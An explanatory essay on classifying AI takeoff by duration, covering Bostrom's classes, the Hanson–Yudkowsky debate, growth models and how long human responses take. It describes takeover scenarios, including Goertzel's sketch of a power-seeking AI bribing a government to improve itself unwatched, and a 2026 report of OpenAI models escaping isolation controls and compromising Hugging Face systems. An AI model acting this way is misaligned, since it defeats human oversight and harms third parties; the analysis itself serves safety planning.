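# Fast, moderate and slow AI takeoff: classifying the transition to superintelligence by how long it takes

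## What takeoff duration measures

An AI takeoff is the transition from machines of roughly human ability to strong superintelligence, meaning intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible takeoffs by how long they would last. A fast takeoff would last minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

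The length of a takeoff matters because it determines how much time governments, companies and rival AI projects have to act. Thirty years would allow responses that thirty hours would not. But it is not obvious when a takeoff begins or ends. Writers disagree about whether a takeoff would be "fast" partly because they measure from different starting points.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Bostrom bases his definition on a graph on page 63 of the book. The graph plots the intellectual capability of the most advanced machine system of the day against time, as a single curve that rises past several marks.

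The lowest mark is the human baseline, the ability of a representative adult with the information and technical aids available in developed countries in 2014. The takeoff starts when a machine roughly matches this adult. The next mark is the civilization baseline, the combined intellectual ability of all humanity in 2014. The takeoff ends at a still higher level, strong superintelligence, though the system may keep improving afterwards.

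Both baselines stay at their 2014 level even if people later become more capable. This is sensible because early AI systems might increase human ability. If the baselines rose with it, a machine could improve tenfold and be no nearer to the end of its takeoff.

The end of a takeoff is defined less exactly than the baselines. "Vastly greater" is not quantified, and a system with twice humanity's 2014 ability would have passed the civilization baseline but would not obviously have completed the takeoff. Identifying the start also takes some judgement, because a machine can far outdo the average adult at one kind of task and fail at another. A year's uncertainty about when a takeoff started or ended hardly matters if it lasted several decades, but could change its class if it lasted several days.

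The graph also marks the crossover, the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from the work of people and other machines. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a summary written for an online reading group on the book, describes this as the point when the inputs to a project are mostly its own outputs.

Grace used Google to show how demanding that is. Suppose Google makes searching 10% faster. Its employees spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day searching, about 0.5% of their working time, so the company saves about 0.05% of its time and makes its next improvements 1.0005 times as fast. That feedback would take a long time to have a noticeable effect. If Google's products also fed its employees, drove their cars and organized their thoughts, and all of these services became 10% more efficient at once, the staff might become nearly 10%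 more productive, and the feedback would start to be noticeable.

Grace also modelled two hypothetical projects, each starting at a tenth of the size of the world and growing at the same initial rate. One supplies all its own inputs, and its growth becomes explosive much sooner and more abruptly. The other initially gets most of its help from outside, and it reaches the crossover only when it is as large as the world.

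"Mainly" draws a line across a continuum. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses one term, recursive self-improvement, for the whole range from humans doing almost all the research to AI doing most of it. Where the line falls makes little difference to timing a takeoff, because takeoff is measured from human parity to strong superintelligence regardless of when the crossover happens. The graph puts the crossover between the two baselines, but Bostrom writes only that a system may pass such a point at some time during the takeoff, and Grace takes the curve to be an example, not a prediction.

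### A late start and a short takeoff

The stretch of the graph to the left of the human baseline is the time until takeoff. People in the field call their expectations about when human-level AI will arrive "timelines". AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines an AI timeline as an expectation about how much time will pass before important AI events. Takeoff duration is a separate quantity. If a machine reaches the human baseline at time *H* and strong superintelligence at time *S*, the time until takeoff is *H* minus the present date, and the takeoff duration is *S* minus *H*.

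Someone who expects *H* in 2090 and *S* a week later believes in a late start and a fast takeoff, while someone who expects *H* in 2030 and *S* in 2080 believes in an early start and a slow takeoff. The first person expects superintelligence ten years later than the second, despite expecting a faster takeoff. So "it's a long way off" doesn't answer a worry about speed. In the caption to his graph, Bostrom also distinguishes when a takeoff happens from how fast it is.

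The same cause can make a takeoff start later and take less time. On page 69 Bostrom imagines that programmers have nearly everything they need for human-level AI except one key insight, and the takeoff is delayed because they take a long time to find it. Other ingredients may accumulate in the meantime, so when somebody has the idea, the system could jump from below human level to far above it. A commenter on Grace's summary objects that large projects seldom wait on one last idea, and that the same story would fit any technology. That is a fair point about how likely the case is, but it doesn't affect the distinction between start and duration.

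Keeping the two apart still requires agreement on *H*. Tyler points out in *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?* that what improves itself will probably be an existing company, including its people and computers, rather than a lone machine. If Google produced the first system to take off, one could start the clock in 1996, when Google began as a research project at Stanford, and some 15 years would already have passed when Tyler spoke. Bostrom's human baseline applies only to the machine, so everything Google did before its best system matched an ordinary adult would belong to the time until takeoff.

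How steeply the curve would climb is an empirical matter, and Bostrom approaches it on page 65 with a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how little the system improves for a given amount of effort. Bostrom calls the expression qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms. It helps explain why the crossover matters. Past that point, the system supplies most of the effort, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. Bostrom concludes that if a takeoff happens, it will probably be explosive, and that a slow one is improbable. Grace laid out the argument in ten steps and did not think it held.

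### From two classes to three

Writers were sorting takeoffs by their suddenness well before 2014. In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organized a debate on the "singularity", the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's name for the coming of superhuman intelligence. Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that 34 people were invited to comment, among them Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Thirteen commented, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians email list.

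Vinge's contribution to that discussion, *Singularity* (1998), offers three possibilities "for planning purposes": the singularity does not happen (or nobody can recognize it), there is a hard takeoff, or there is a soft takeoff. Vinge gave no durations. He ranked the likelihoods, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very hard takeoff out of finely distributed computer systems first, and no singularity at all second, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity. He remarked that intelligence amplification, the use of technology to raise human intelligence, might be slow to develop and explosive once it happened, which is in effect a late start and a short takeoff.

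Later definitions included durations. The glossary of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) defines a hard takeoff as one in which a mind goes from prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence to superintelligence "over the course of days or hours". Under this definition, the measured period can begin below Bostrom's human baseline.

In a 2005 conference talk, Vinge said that a soft takeoff would take years, and that people might disagree about exactly when it began and ended. A hard takeoff would take perhaps less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. He compared the warning it would give to that before an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought it was quite possibly beyond any rational planning. He saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff. He favoured intelligence amplification partly because it could let researchers keep up with events, even if it might not slow the transition.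 Vinge was already linking a takeoff's duration to people's ability to respond, and Bostrom's classes depend on the same link.

Vinge's two categories, however, leave a gap between them. A transition of three weeks or eight months is too long to be hard and too short to be soft. The soft category also has no upper limit, so it includes both a three-year transition and a sixty-year one.

Yudkowsky argued that no takeoff would fall in the gap. In an essay of 1 December 2008, he wrote that by "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He considered a process that is good at improving other things and starts to improve itself. The process soon stalls if each improvement leads to too little further improvement, and runs away if each leads to more. Progress at a pace that people would find natural requires returns that diminish at exactly the right rate, which Yudkowsky called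 the soft takeoff "keyhole". *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a later repost of the essay, summarizes the conclusion: the process should either "flatline, or FOOM", where FOOM is Yudkowsky's word for the runaway case.

Yudkowsky continued this dispute with Hanson in *True Sources of Disagreement* and the posts of the following days, adding some arithmetic on 9 December. A processor running at two billion cycles a second performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century, a small gap on a logarithmic scale. He concluded that an AI that takes off at all will probably do so in less than a week or more than a century, and that in the second case a faster AI will overtake it. Bostrom's moderate class falls entirely between a week and a century, the range Yudkowsky considered unlikely.

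Yudkowsky rightly called this a "pretty naive version" of the point, because processor cycles are the right unit only if processor speed determines how fast takeoff happens. If the machine has to wait for chip deliveries, laboratory results or people's signatures, human timescales matter too.

Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about when to start measuring. Hanson estimated that for a single AI to go from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week, its capability would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, a rate far beyond what most AI researchers or growth economists would estimate. Yudkowsky answered that twenty orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right to him either. He expected some number of years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, and growth of two to six orders of magnitude from there to advanced nanotechnology.

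The next day Yudkowsky softened his position on duration. He wrote that his core argument did not require a FOOM to take only a week and would still hold if it took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard-of.

That short exchange is the best argument for a third class. In Vinge's terms, a two-year transition is soft, and so among the hopeful ones. Yudkowsky thought it could still end with one AI far ahead of everything else. Hanson thought it might leave time to stop that AI. They disagreed about whether outsiders would find out and whether they could act in the months that remained. The words "hard" and "soft" didn't let them separate the cases where this disagreement matters most. Bostrom's moderate class does, because it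 covers takeoffs long enough for people to respond but too short for them to build new institutions first.

AI researcher Ben Goertzel's blog post *Semihard Takeoff* (2014) proposed a category for an AI that takes a few years to go from slightly below human level to massively above it, with people and institutions involved throughout. Goertzel thought a five-minute takeoff unlikely, partly because someone would probably notice the system ordering hardware or behaving oddly on the network. He also argued that a human-level AI that wanted power would find a sudden grab too risky. It would do better to make money on the financial markets, settle in a country whose leaders it could bribe, and improve itself there at its own pace. Goertzel added that five years from toddler level to human level, and five more to superhuman level, would still be a FOOM on the scale of human history.

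The older terms "hard" and "soft" are still used alongside Bostrom's three, but they don't match them exactly. "Hard" is close to "fast", but "soft" is not the same as "slow". *AI takeoff*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, counts a transition of months as hard, so an eight-month takeoff is hard by that definition and moderate by Bostrom's. An eight-year takeoff is soft by Vinge's definition and also moderate by Bostrom's.

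## The three categories and where their boundaries lie

Bostrom's rule for sorting takeoffs by duration into fast, moderate and slow is less precise than it looks, because he gave it twice in different words. He defines the classes on pages 63 and 64 of *Superintelligence*, in chapter 4, and describes them again on page 78, at the start of chapter 5.

| Class | Chapter 4 | Chapter 5 |
|---|---|---|
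| Fast | "some short temporal interval, such as minutes, hours, or days" | "completed over the course of hours, days, or weeks" |
| Moderate | "some intermediary temporal interval, such as months or years" | "poised in between" |
| Slow | "some long temporal interval, such as decades or centuries" | "stretching over many years or decades" |

Chapter 4 leaves out weeks, so a three-week takeoff falls between "days" and "months" there, but it is fast in chapter 5. A fifteen-year takeoff falls between "years" and "decades" in chapter 4 and looks slow in chapter 5. An eight-year takeoff might even change from moderate in chapter 4 to slow in chapter 5, depending on how many years count as "many". Chapter 5 also omits minutes and centuries, but this causes no problem, since a ten-minute takeoff is clearly fast.

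The words "such as" introduce examples, not limits. Bostrom is more definite elsewhere in the book. In a box on technology races, he lists six gaps between a leading country and its nearest follower, from one month to 60 months, and describes them as longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. So a fast takeoff must last less than a month, and a slow one more than five years. He also calls a one-year takeoff "medium", a word he uses interchangeably with "moderate". He thinks the time children need to grow up counts strongly against a fast or moderate takeoff through genetic enhancement, which suggests that a takeoff paced by human generations would be slow.

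That settles most cases but leaves open the ranges from about a week to a month and from five years to about twenty. In one of the book's most concrete scenarios, Bostrom imagines an AI that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a computer's speed. Within a few weeks, it masters everything in the Library of Congress and becomes at least weakly superintelligent. He thinks this could set off a takeoff, though the takeoff would not end at weak superintelligence.

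The two chapters probably differ because Chapter 4 is about what people could do during a takeoff, while Chapter 5 is about whether a second project would start its takeoff before the first had finished. Rival projects are typically months or years apart, so it makes little difference to the competition between them whether a takeoff lasts three hours or three weeks. The difference matters to a government, because in three weeks ministers could meet many times, consult allies and send inspectors. A three-week takeoff is therefore plainly fast for classifying competition between projects, but closer to moderate for classifying how people could respond.

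Bostrom writes that he distinguishes the classes by steepness, but steepness alone would not give these boundaries. Measured in orders of magnitude, the classes have very unequal widths. The fast class, from one minute to one week, spans a factor of about 10,000. The moderate class, from one month to ten years, spans a factor of 120, and the slow class, from ten years to three centuries, a factor of 30. Dividing the whole range into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale would put the boundaries at about nine hours and seven months, so a two-day takeoff would share a class with a three-month one.

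Each category groups takeoffs by what people have time to do. In a fast takeoff, which lasts minutes or days, they can carry out plans made beforehand. In a moderate takeoff, which lasts months or years, they can also turn existing institutions to the new problem, but have too little time to build new ones. A slow takeoff lasts decades, which is long enough to build new institutions. Takeoffs of a minute and a day both count as fast because a parliament can't do much in either, even though a machine working at electronic speed can do vastly more in a day.

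### One curve, several classes

In Box 4 (pages 75 to 77), Bostrom sets out two simple models of an intelligence explosion, which make a good test of the classes. Both start from the ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance. Optimization power combines effort from the system itself, its project and the rest of the world. The crossover comes when the system contributes more than the other two together.

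In the simpler model, recalcitrance stays constant and all the effort comes from an AI that devotes its whole intelligence to improving itself. Intelligence then grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. A thousandfold gain takes about ten doublings from any starting level, so the doubling time determines whether the takeoff is fast, moderate or slow. Bostrom thinks a doubling could take seconds in some scenarios, so the thousandfold gain would take minutes. At one doubling a month, it would take about ten months.

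The other model begins with people doing the work. They supply a constant effort, *c*, and the system's capability, *I*, doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of improvements in chips and software combined. Constant effort produces steady doubling only if recalcitrance falls as capability rises, so Bostrom sets recalcitrance equal to 1/*I*. Before the crossover, then:

d*I*/d*t* = *c* ÷ (1/*I*) = *cI*

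With time in months, an 18-month doubling makes *c* equal to (ln 2)/18. At the crossover the system contributes as much as everybody else, so *I* = *c*. From there on, the system's effort joins the outside effort:

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) ÷ (1/*I*) = (*c* + *I*)*I*

To find how long a given gain takes, let *x* be the system's capability as a multiple of its capability at the crossover, so that *I* = *cx*. The equation becomes:

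d*x*/d*t* = *cx*(1 + *x*)

Moving every *x* to one side gives d*x*/[*x*(1 + *x*)] = *c* d*t*. The fraction 1/[*x*(1 + *x*)] is the same as 1/*x* − 1/(1 + *x*), and each of those terms integrates to a logarithm. Starting from the crossover, where *x* = 1 and *t* = 0, the result is:

ln[2*x*/(1 + *x*)] = *ct*

Substituting for *c* gives the time in months:

*t* = 18 × log₂[2*x*/(1 + *x*)]

The first doubling takes 18 × log₂(4/3), or 7.5 months. A thousandfold gain takes 17.97 months. As *x* grows, 2*x*/(1 + *x*) approaches 2 without reaching it, so any finite gain takes less than 18 months. In the model, capability becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom notes that the model would break down as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner.

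The early gains take up most of the 18 months. Capability takes 15.5 months to reach ten times its crossover level, and just over two more months to reach 100 times that level. Growing from 100 to 1,000 times takes about a week, and growing from 1,000 to 10,000 times takes about 17 hours.

None of this yet says how long the takeoff lasts, because the takeoff starts at the human baseline and the model starts at the crossover. Suppose that the human baseline lies ten doublings below the crossover. Ten doublings are a factor of 1,024, so a system at the human baseline would contribute about a thousandth as much effort as its developers and the outside world. At 18 months each, those doublings add 15 years. Other starting points give other classes, all on the same curve:

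| Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration | Class in chapter 4 | Class in chapter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times crossover capability | 1,000 times crossover capability | 1 week | fast | fast |
| Crossover | 1,000 times crossover capability | 18 months | moderate | moderate |
| 4 doublings below crossover | 1,000 times crossover capability | 7.5 years | moderate | moderate or slow |
| 10 doublings below crossover | 1,000 times crossover capability | 16.5 years | between moderate and slow | slow |
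| 20 doublings below crossover | 1,000 times crossover capability | 31.5 years | slow | slow |

Bostrom's definition measures a takeoff from the point when a system reaches the human baseline. But an official who first heard of the project when its system had reached 100 times crossover capability would have only about a week before that capability grew another tenfold. For that official, the takeoff would effectively be fast, even though it had started about 16 and a half years earlier.

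On this curve, the length of the takeoff hardly depends on whether strong superintelligence, defined as "vastly greater" than humanity, means ten times or a million times greater, because all gains beyond 1,000 times the crossover capability take 19 hours in total. It depends heavily on where the human baseline lies relative to the crossover, since each doubling between them adds a year and a half. Bostrom's graph puts the crossover above the human baseline but has no scale, so it doesn't show how many doublings to add.

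Oddly, the model also leaves out the system's own effort until the crossover and then adds all of it at once, which doubles the total effort. If the system's effort is counted from the beginning, the formula for *t* also holds before the crossover, and the climb from ten doublings below it takes 13.5 years instead of 15, which doesn't change the class.

The assumption about recalcitrance matters far more. Growth speeds up in the model because the system adds its own effort and because each improvement makes the next one easier. Together, these two effects produce a thousandfold gain in 18 months. If people went on supplying all the effort after the crossover while recalcitrance kept falling, the same gain would take 15 years. If the system contributed but recalcitrance stayed at its crossover level, it would take about 13.5 years. With neither effect, it would take more than 2,000 years.

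Bostrom offers both models as illustrations, and claims only that feedback around the crossover tends to make a takeoff faster. The arithmetic supports this claim, but it doesn't show that a takeoff would be fast or moderate. The 18-month result depends on recalcitrance continuing to fall at the same rate relative to capability through another thousandfold gain, which the historical trend behind the 18-month doubling can't establish. The last tenfold gain would also take only a week, which is too short to build chip factories. Bostrom expects growth that depends on physical construction to take somewhat longer than growth from better algorithms or existing hardware.

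### Timing a takeoff by single feats

Marking the start and end of a takeoff with feats that anybody would recognize is one way to avoid arguing about scales. Scott Alexander's blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) does this with a hypothetical toy AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January. If it has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started to build a ring around the sun by 1 February, Alexander calls that a hard takeoff.

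The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and was then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

Alexander's month-long example of a sudden transition starts earlier than Bostrom's takeoff. It begins with a cow-level AI, far below the human baseline, so part of January would count as time until takeoff. Alexander starts there because of a "zoological IQ" he imagines in the Slate Star Codex essay, based on how much evolutionary work it took to reach each level. Nematode worms score 1, cows 90, chimpanzees 99 and modern humans 100. On that scale, most of the work is done by the time an AI reaches cow level, and Alexander suggests that the rest might be a matter of simulating more neurons.

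The essay also defines a hard takeoff without mentioning time, as a "subjective discontinuity" in how research progress turns into the ability to get things done. By that definition, a small research advance that took ten years, perhaps because the money ran out, could still produce a hard takeoff. Only the essay's example gives a length of time, a month, which is hard to match to Bostrom's fast takeoff. A month is longer than the "days" of his chapter 4, about as long as the "weeks" of chapter 5, and equal to the shortest of the technology gaps that he described as longer than a fast takeoff.

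Half of this scenario happened in November 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked it.

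No ring was built around the sun after the proof, but Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether this was the beginning of advanced superintelligence. Bostrom had also connected the hypothesis with engineering on the scale of the solar system, as Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. He imagined an AI that, when asked to prove the hypothesis, converts the solar system into computing hardware, which is far more than the actual proof needed. His scenario was a warning about badly chosen goals, not a forecast of takeoff speed.

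The episode shows why one feat can't measure general capability. Alexander's two feats didn't measure the same thing. Williams suggests that skill of this kind may not extend much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so that an AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The ring would have required mining, manufacturing and spaceflight as well as intelligence.

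*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a report in the magazine *Quanta* that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. The proof therefore doesn't show when an AI could have done it unaided, and measuring takeoff by the time between feats requires that date.

The start would be just as hard to date. By Williams' account, OpenAI announced the first solution by a language model to a somewhat famous problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, exactly six months before Alpöge's release. In September the company solved another of the great open problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Measuring from the Erdős problem to the Riemann hypothesis would give a moderate takeoff of six months. But that takeoff would be in mathematics only, and it would neither start at the human baseline nor end at strong superintelligence.

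Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a more worrying interpretation from Yudkowsky, who called the proof the result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to anything that one can definitely test, including improving AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing that it has produced a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which isn't weapons-grade, though the same process might soon produce uranium that is.

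If he is right, the proof is relevant to the crossover, because an AI that can do this kind of mathematics may soon do more of the work of improving itself. Williams also thinks the proof could foreshadow faster progress in the coming months, though he adds that nobody knows. The proof is therefore useful evidence about how steep the curve will be, even though it doesn't mark a particular point on it.

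Surprise at the proof is weaker evidence. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous set that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. The proof came earlier than they expected, which is a reason to expect other milestones sooner too, but we can't infer from one early milestone how long the gap between two milestones will be.

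The checking of the proof illustrates Bostrom's classes better than the proof itself does. Mathematicians verified 17 million lines in a day because the checking programs already existed. The criteria also existed already. As Torres notes, they correspond to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release. Quick work with tools prepared in advance is roughly what Bostrom thinks people could manage in a fast takeoff. But Williams expects mathematicians to spend months going through the argument for insights, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, thinks that distilling its ideas will take years.

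### Where later writers drew the lines

In 2016 Alexander wrote an FAQ on superintelligence, loosely adapted from Bostrom's book. It keeps the names fast, moderate and slow, and assigns weeks to the fast class by describing a fast takeoff as taking "only days or weeks". For the other two classes, Alexander gives worked examples instead of time limits.

Two of the examples show how much the length of a takeoff depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. In both, AI gains two points a year. The first uses an imaginary scale on which an average person scores 100 and Einstein 200. Machines match the average person in 2070 and in 2190 reach 340, which is as far above Einstein as Einstein is above a "village idiot". That is a slow takeoff of 120 years. In the second, Alexander spaces the scale by how long evolution took to get from one level to the next, which puts the average person at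 98 and Einstein at 100. Machines match the average person in 2054 and are as far above Einstein as he is above the village idiot by 2060. Alexander calls this six-year takeoff moderate.

People can agree on endpoints with names like "Einstein" and still disagree about the distance between them. Bostrom's baselines have the same problem. One could count humanity's combined ability as billions of times one adult's, based on headcount, or as much less, since people duplicate each other's work and coordinate badly.

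Alexander's argument for a fast takeoff again depends on when the clock starts. He imagines an AI that starts on 1 January by making a breakthrough in AI research every nine days, and becomes about 10% faster with each one. By his reckoning it makes one breakthrough a day by 20 March and one every second by the night of 29 March. The whole process takes about three months, longer than the "days or weeks" he allows a fast takeoff, so it fits only if the clock starts in mid-March. As in Box 4, the last stretch of an accelerating curve is fast even if the curve as a whole is moderate.

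LessWrong's wiki uses the older pair of classes and puts the boundary between months and years. It also uses a different endpoint, when the AI is both superintelligent and capable enough to control the fate of civilization. That endpoint depends partly on the state of the world, since an equally intelligent AI might reach it sooner if weapons, factories and power stations all ran on networked computers.

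| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Shortest class | Middle class | Longest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, chapter 4 | Human baseline | Strong superintelligence | Minutes, hours or days | Months or years | Decades or centuries |
| Bostrom, chapter 5 | Human level | Strongly superhuman level | Hours, days or weeks | In between | Many years or decades |
| Slate Star Codex, 2015 | Cow level (example) | Riemann hypothesis proved, ring begun (example) | One month (example) | None | No figure |
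| Alexander's questions and answers, 2016 | Below human level | Far beyond Einstein | Days or weeks | About one to six years (examples) | 120 years (example) |
| LessWrong wiki | A threshold, often human level | Able to control civilization's fate | Minutes, days or months | None | Years or decades |

A takeoff lasting weeks is easier to classify than chapter 4 alone suggests. Every source after chapter 4 that gives a range puts it in the shortest class, though the wiki does so only by implication, since weeks fall between the days and months it lists. A takeoff lasting months is harder to classify, because the wiki's hard class includes part of Bostrom's moderate one. The upper boundary is even less clear. A takeoff of fifteen years is soft in the wiki and probably slow in chapter 5, but it does not clearly fit any class in chapter 4.

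The starting points in the table also differ, and researchers' forecasts suggest how much this could matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, reports a large survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, it was 2116. People can call either milestone "human-level AI", but the two dates are 69 years apart, so someone who started the clock at full automation might find that the whole takeoff had already happened. Rewording the question without changing the definition could move the answers by another ten to fifteen years.

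Sarma and colleagues also suggest events that should make planners reconsider assumptions of a long wait for advanced AI. One is AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. Another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. This second event resembles the crossover but differs from it, because the half that people still did could delay everything else. Its advantage is that a laboratory could try to measure it, whereas Bostrom gives no unit for optimization power.

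## What each duration leaves people time to do

In a fast takeoff, people could rely only on plans made beforehand. In a moderate one, they could also use existing institutions, and in a slow one they would have time to build new institutions. Bostrom supports this grouping with examples of how people might respond in each case.

In a slow takeoff, people can test one approach after another. Universities can train new experts, groups that are losing out can campaign, and countries that fear an arms race can negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them. If the world turns out to need more secure infrastructure or mass surveillance of AI researchers, governments have time to set it up. Bostrom adds that most preparations made before a slow takeoff would become obsolete because people would gradually find better solutions.

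A fast takeoff leaves hardly any time to deliberate, and people may notice nothing unusual until it is too late. If the takeoff lasts several days, someone might have time for a simple act, which Bostrom compares to opening the "nuclear suitcase" that lets a president order a nuclear strike. Opening the suitcase is useful only because people built it and decided who may open it long before.

Moderate takeoffs give people some chance to respond, but little time to analyze the situation, test different approaches or solve complicated coordination problems. Bostrom thinks people couldn't develop new systems in time, such as political systems, surveillance regimes or network security protocols.

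These claims all rest on one comparison. If a response takes time *L* and the takeoff lasts time *D*, people can complete the response only if *L* is no longer than *D*. For a takeoff's duration to settle what people can do, four things have to be true:

1. Every response has a minimum time, *L*.
2. People start to respond when the takeoff starts, because they notice it then.
3. AI doesn't make the response itself any faster.
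4. Nobody chooses *D*. It depends only on the technology.

Bostrom doesn't commit himself to all four assumptions. He points out, for example, that an outsider might intervene before a takeoff began. But anyone who infers which responses are possible from a takeoff's duration alone has to accept all four.

### How long responses take

Some well-documented cases give an idea of *L*:

| Response | Start | Finish | Time |
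|---|---|---|---|
| Settling the Cuban missile crisis | President Kennedy learns of the missiles, 16 October 1962 | Soviet leader Khrushchev agrees to remove them, 28 October 1962 | 13 days |
| Hotline between Washington and Moscow | End of the crisis, October 1962 | Line in service, August 1963 | 10 months |
| First widely tested Covid-19 vaccine | Scientists publish the virus's genome, January 2020 | Britain authorizes the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, December 2020 | Under 11 months |
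| EU AI Act | European Commission proposes it, April 2021 | Act enters into force, August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Nuclear non-proliferation treaty | UN General Assembly calls for a treaty, December 1961 | Treaty enters into force, March 1970 | 8 years 3 months |

Only the missile crisis would fit into a takeoff of a few weeks. The two superpowers handled it with the leaders, diplomats and navies they already had, then took ten months to set up a better way to communicate. This is close to Bostrom's distinction between applying existing systems and building new ones.

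But his moderate class covers both sides of the distinction. People would have time for none of the other four responses in a three-month takeoff, but for all of them except the treaty in a five-year one. So Bostrom is probably right that people couldn't build much in a moderate takeoff that lasts months, but he is probably too pessimistic about one that lasts years.

Lead times can also shrink. Vaccines often used to take around ten years to develop, but the Covid-19 vaccines took less than one. This was partly because researchers had already spent years on the underlying technology and on related viruses, and partly because governments paid for production before the trials had finished. Preparation is therefore valuable in a moderate takeoff too, because it makes some responses just fast enough that would otherwise be too slow.

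In other ways the table is too optimistic. It counts from a formal starting point, but people often knew about the problem long before then. The non-proliferation treaty took effect more than 24 years after the bombing of Hiroshima. The table also includes only completed responses. It leaves out the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, which was never adopted.

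A response can also be out of date by the time it is ready. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models. During a takeoff, AI would change much more in 19 months than it did then.

People can often respond in less time, but less well, so there is no sharp line between having enough time and having too little. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) quotes Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations. He believed the Americans would have taken a quite different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

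### When people notice

The time people have to respond runs from the moment they notice the problem, which could be years before the takeoff or well into it. Using *H* again for the date when a machine reaches the human baseline and *S* for the date of strong superintelligence, and writing *N* for the date when people notice:

time to respond = *S* − *N* = (*S* − *H*) + (*H* − *N*)

The first bracket is the takeoff duration. The second is the warning time, which is negative if people notice the takeoff only after it starts. A one-week takeoff with five years' warning gives people five years and a week to act. A three-year takeoff that nobody outside the project hears about for 30 months leaves outsiders six months. The formula may overstate the time available, because people could lose the ability to intervene some time before *S*.

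Whether there would be a warning depends partly on how people build the machine. Bostrom expects that people trying to copy a human brain in software would first copy an insect's brain, an obvious milestone from which they could estimate how much work remained. He thinks other kinds of AI may offer no such milestone, and that researchers might seem lost until a breakthrough showed they were almost finished.

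In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that the length of the machine-learning tasks AI models could generally complete was doubling about every seven months. If the trend continued, within three to six years AI would be able to do many tasks that take human experts up to a month. Anyone who took this seriously had years of notice that AI might automate a lot of research.

More alarming signs came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that, in a test of hacking skills with some safeguards reduced, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this incident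 and preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety.

So people noticed, and one company responded, while strong superintelligence was still some way off. Such a warning is evidence that models can already do dangerous things, but it doesn't show how much time is left, and a government that waits for a clearer sign uses up time it could have spent responding. Outsiders also get less warning than insiders if a project keeps its progress secret.

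### Whether AI speeds up the response

A short takeoff would be less of a problem if AI helped people respond as much as it sped up everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would help with some things much more than others.

They expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. On the trends they describe, the research effort that AI could supply grows at least 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper and the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. Once AI contributes as much research effort as people do, total research effort starts to grow at something like AI's rate.

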